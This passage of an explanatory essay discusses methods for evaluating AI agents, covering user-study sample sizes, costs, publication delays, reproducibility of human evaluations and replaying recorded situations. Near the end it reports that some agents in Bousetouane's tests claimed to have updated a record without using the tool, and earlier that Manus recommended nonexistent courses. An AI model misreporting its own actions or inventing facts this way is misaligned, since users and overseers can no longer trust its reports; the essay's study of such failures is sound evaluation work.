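Running the same tasks again costs little, but it has the same limitation as giving one participant more tasks. Suppose an agent's true success rates on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points. Ten runs of all 165 tasks would reduce the margin of error from 7.5 points to 4.9, but even unlimited runs would still leave a margin of at least 4.6, because another set of 165 tasks might be easier or harder. Adding tasks requires people to write them and check the answers, and τ-bench's faulty answer keys show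 how difficult that is.

### Finding problems with a small study

Measuring how often something goes wrong takes many participants, but discovering that it can go wrong takes only one who runs into it. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants encounters it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this chance for several sample sizes. Twelve was the most common sample size in an analysis of papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

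| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 12 participants | 31 participants | 300 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 27% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A study of 31 people will probably reveal a problem that affects one user in 20, but probably miss one that affects one in 100. Finding rare but dangerous failures requires a much larger study, or automated tests that deliberately trigger them.

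For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people in the United States using two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, which can search the web and control a computer. The participants often used chatbots but had never used agents. In a one-hour video call, each participant worked on two of three tasks for up to 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. The three tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

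Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well, as the researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do. But Shome and colleagues identified five kinds of difficulty:

- Participants didn't know what the agents could do or what was expected of them. When Operator asked one person to take over and sign in to Google Slides, it felt like "throwing the job back at me".
- The agents expected trust they hadn't earned, for example by asking for account passwords or planning a trip without asking about preferences.
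- They didn't adapt to how closely people wanted to be involved. Some participants wanted a pause button, and others wanted only the finished work.
- They produced so much information about their progress that people missed the important parts.
- They didn't recognise their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that had blocked it, and Manus recommended courses that didn't exist.

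Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed their own computer or didn't realise that anything had failed. A benchmark would record that the task failed, but not that the user was waiting for an agent that had stopped working.

The study is much weaker as a measurement. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 31 is about 29% to 62%. Participants also rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Manus scored 90.6 for making slides and Operator scored 69.8, while Operator led by 10.8 points for holiday planning. Only 9 to 13 people used each agent for each task. After a strict correction for testing three tasks, the difference for slides remains significant but the difference for holiday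 planning does not. Shome and colleagues describe the tests as context rather than firm evidence.

The small groups also made less common problems easy to miss. Only ten people made slides with Operator, so a fault that affected 5% of users on that task had a 40% chance of being found. Even that figure depends on the researchers noticing every problem that occurred, which is why it helped to watch participants and ask them what they thought was happening.

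Once a study has revealed a problem, software can often count how many times it occurs. Shome and colleagues suggest measuring how often an agent gets stuck in a loop, how long it takes to recover and how often users have to intervene. A program could find loops in the logs of thousands of automated runs. Current agents are much more capable than the 2025 versions, and researchers could use such a test to check whether the newer agents still get stuck, without doing another round of interviews.

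### The cost of people and agents

Paying members of the public to take part is often a small expense. In the medical trial at Oxford, Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. Shome and colleagues paid $25 each, or $775 in total. These figures exclude the time of the researchers who designed the studies, the seven doctors who prepared the medical cases, and the interviewers. That time probably cost far more.

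Experts are much more expensive. Comparing agents with success rates of 60% and 65% would take 2,940 sessions. If each lasted an hour, pay would total $73,500 at the $25 an hour that Shome and colleagues paid, but $441,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first experiment. Pay may also not be enough to recruit experts, as METR found when many developers refused to work without AI.

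Automated tests of agents can now be expensive. At the median costs Arena recorded for coding tasks, running 165 tasks ten times would cost about $54,600 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $13,800 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These are rough estimates, because benchmark tasks may be shorter or longer than Arena's.

A user study includes the cost of running the agent as well as participants' pay, so replacing simulated users with people never saves money. But as agents become more expensive to run, participants' pay makes up a smaller share of the total. Fable 5.2 cost $33 per task on Arena, so paying a participant $25 for an hour to work on one task would raise the cost by about 75%.

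Cost also limits the number of automated runs. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents in finance, healthcare and programming with ten 50-turn runs for each of 47 set-ups, a total of 23,500 turns. Bousetouane chose ten runs as a compromise between statistical reliability, cost and time.

### Delays

Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks, from 21 August to 14 October 2024. They submitted the article to *Nature Medicine* in May 2025, and the journal accepted it in October. The article appeared about sixteen months after data collection ended. By then, newer models had replaced the three they tested.

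Most of that delay came from analysis, writing and peer review, which a benchmark paper also requires. A company testing its own product could have had the trial's main results within weeks. Even eight weeks is too long for a developer who releases a new version every few days, so automated tests are the only practical way to check each version.

Publication delays matter more to outsiders. Shome and colleagues posted their paper in September 2025 and presented it at a conference in May 2026. By then, OpenAI had made Operator part of ChatGPT Agent, so buyers couldn't assume the scores applied to the newer product. Observations about what confuses people probably stay useful longer than scores, since people still need a way to supervise any agent that acts on their behalf.

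### Repeating human evaluations

The objection about repeatability has the best evidence, mainly from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeated published human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP). *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), which describes the search for experiments to repeat, found that only 13% of the papers considered were practical enough to repeat and had enough information available. All but one of the experiments the project selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable. The organisers decided to standardise each experiment before having two laboratories run it.

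Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) found flaws in every experiment they examined for *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*. In some, researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs or published numbers that didn't match their data. A larger sample would not correct such mistakes, and researchers had rarely looked for them. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, by Belz, Thomson and colleagues, notes that NLP researchers almost never repeat human evaluations to check whether they get the same results.

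Some repeated experiments agreed closely with the originals. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments. The table shows how many evaluators took part in each repeat and how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original. The last column is a coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of the original and repeated scores by their average. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor.

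| What people judged | Evaluators per repeat | Pairs in the same order | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Which of two texts was closer in meaning to the original | 120 | 6 of 6, in both repeats | 4 |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| How well a sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 6 of 15 | 30 |
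| Better of two summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other | 34 |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 2 | 1 of 3 | 59 |

In the readability experiment, the second group of evaluators scored every system lower than the first group had. The best automatic system's score fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the order of the systems stayed the same. A company could therefore have trusted the ranking but not a claim that its system scored 4.7. But the system rated best at keeping a sentence's meaning in the original experiment came last in the repeat.

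ReproHum's results for 2023 to 2025 cover 26 experiments. By the researchers' own thresholds, repeatability was good in about 8, medium in 13 and poor in 5. Experiments with more evaluators and simple choices were usually more repeatable, and the two worst results came from experiments that asked people to count things. Comparing systems directly seemed more repeatable than rating them one at a time. The average variation was 16 for direct comparisons and 23 for individual ratings, but with so few experiments, that difference could easily be due to chance.

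ReproHum may give too favourable a picture of the field, because the original researchers had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), an earlier repeat named for this kind of help, repeated a test of a program for finding translation errors and confirmed the main conclusions but not all of the detailed results.

ReproHum mostly covered evaluations by outside readers, not user studies. In a user study, each participant has a different conversation with the agent, which adds another source of variation. But many user studies record whether the task succeeded, which avoids the variation that comes from differing opinions. ReproHum's results are therefore better evidence about ratings than about whether people complete a task.

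Researchers may also get different results because they show people different examples. *Better than Random* (2024) found that random samples of a system's outputs can produce different rankings, and that up to 39.3% of papers with human evaluations don't explain how the researchers chose the sample. According to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), researchers increasingly use human evaluation to test AI judges, so unreliable human ratings can also make a judge look better or worse than it is.

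### Repeating automated experiments

Reiter (2024), in *common flaws in nlp evaluation experiments*, suspects that automatic evaluations may be just as flawed as the human ones he studied with Thomson and Belz. Results in *PaperDoctor* (2026) support this suspicion. An AI system tried to rerun experiments from prominent papers at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Of 167 planned reruns, 132 ran, but only 19 of those matched the published number.

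That verdict is probably too harsh on the papers, since the AI system may have set up some experiments incorrectly. The experiments also covered machine learning in general rather than agent benchmarks. Still, using code instead of participants doesn't guarantee a repeatable result. With agents, even changing the simulated customer can alter the score.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) points out that a software bug can persist even when results reproduce, so two laboratories running the same faulty benchmark code may get the same wrong score. ReproHum exposed unstable results partly because it used different evaluators the second time.

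### Participants who use AI

Participants can now ask a chatbot to do a study's task for them. Shome and colleagues asked each person to appear briefly on video to confirm they were human, and then watched their screen. ChatBench blocked copying and pasting. These precautions make cheating harder, but they don't show how many people would have cheated without them.

AI use can bias a result in a predictable direction. Suppose 20% of participants in a study like the medical trial secretly let another chatbot play the patient. If they named a relevant condition as often as the trial's simulated patients (60.7%), and the others did so 34.5% of the time, the measured score would be

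0.8 × 34.5 + 0.2 × 60.7 = 39.7%

The study would then underestimate how much worse people do than simulated users. Supervised sessions are a better safeguard, although they cost more and people may behave differently when someone is watching.

Ordinary, permitted use of AI can make a user study hard to repeat. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still uncommon in 2024, when their control group searched the web. Where search engines now show such summaries, a repeat of the trial would compare chatbots with another form of AI. The result might then differ because the control group had changed, even if the chatbots and their users performed exactly as before.

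### Preregistration and published transcripts

Several of these problems have inexpensive remedies. Thomson and colleagues recommend preregistration, more pilot testing, better code checks, and correcting mistakes after publication. *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) proposes defining every step of an evaluation in advance so that software can carry out some or all of them. This would make it less likely that someone loads the wrong outputs by hand, but a mistake in the software would affect the whole experiment.

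The Oxford trial shows how preregistration helps when a study has to change partway through. Bean and colleagues had planned for exactly 300 people per group, with two cases each. A technical fault then stopped some chatbots from answering, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. They changed the plan to 600 answers per group, with at most two from each person, and reported the change. Without a published plan, readers couldn't tell whether researchers had stopped collecting data when the results looked good.

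Bean and colleagues excluded 493 people who started the study but didn't finish. Of these, 392 left before using a chatbot or doing a task. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly over the four groups, with 20 to 30 in each, so dropout is unlikely to explain the trial's results.

The researchers also published the conversations, answers and code. Others can rescore the answers without recruiting anyone, for example by counting only the first condition each participant named. They can also use the conversations to train simulated patients. Publishing conversations is harder when participants discuss their own illnesses or private code, because removing names may not be enough to protect them.

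### Replaying recorded situations to new agents

Researchers can also reuse what people did in one study to test later agents. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes one such test, the Standardised Test Suite. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team built it for the Playhouse, a simulated house in which one player gives instructions or asks questions and another responds.

The researchers selected 160 situations from recordings of two people playing together. In one situation, a player asks the other to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. The program replays the recording up to that point, with the agent in the second player's place, and then lets the agent act. Human raters watch a video of each attempt and mark it as a success or failure. Each agent attempts every situation ten times, for a total of 1,600 attempts per agent.

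Live tests with people had used about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, more than 180 hours of play. The replay test took less than a sixth of the human time, because raters could skip through the videos and didn't have to think of instructions. It also removed a bias in the live tests, where people gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, which made those agents look better than they were.

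The rank correlation with the live tests was 0.81 for the replay test, 0.64 for scripted tasks scored by a program, and 0.46 for a measure of how well the agent predicted human actions. The published *p*-values imply that the researchers compared about 19 agents, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.56 to 0.92 for the replay test and 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks. The agents also differed greatly (one couldn't see), and the correlations would probably be lower among agents closer in quality.

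*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a later DeepMind study, supports the case against relying on scripted tasks alone. The researchers replayed 162 situations from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. Agents trained to succeed at six scripted tasks did poorly in these situations, while training on human feedback improved the agents' results. Situations that people create are harder to prepare for than a short list of tasks, but developers could still overfit to these 162 if they never replaced any.

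The main limitation is that the person in the recording can't respond to the new agent and stands still after it takes over, so the test can't include a conversation or an exchange of objects. The researchers could test one reply at a time, but they doubt this would show how an agent handles a whole conversation.

A company could apply the method to customer service by restoring its database to its state when a real customer wrote a message, then letting a new agent reply. This would preserve the short, incomplete messages that simulated customers rarely write. But if the new agent asked a question that the original agent hadn't, the recorded conversation would contain no answer, and the company would need a simulated customer or another participant to continue.

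Bousetouane proposes reusing experts' work instead of users' conversations. Experts write difficult situations, scoring rules and required checks once, and software then applies them to every new agent. In the tests, some agents claimed to have updated a record without using the tool that does this, which a program can confirm from the logs. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software, so an independent comparison with ordinary expert review would be more convincing. Experts may also fail to anticipate difficulties like the one Operator's users had when they mistook a request to sign in for a request to make the slides themselves.
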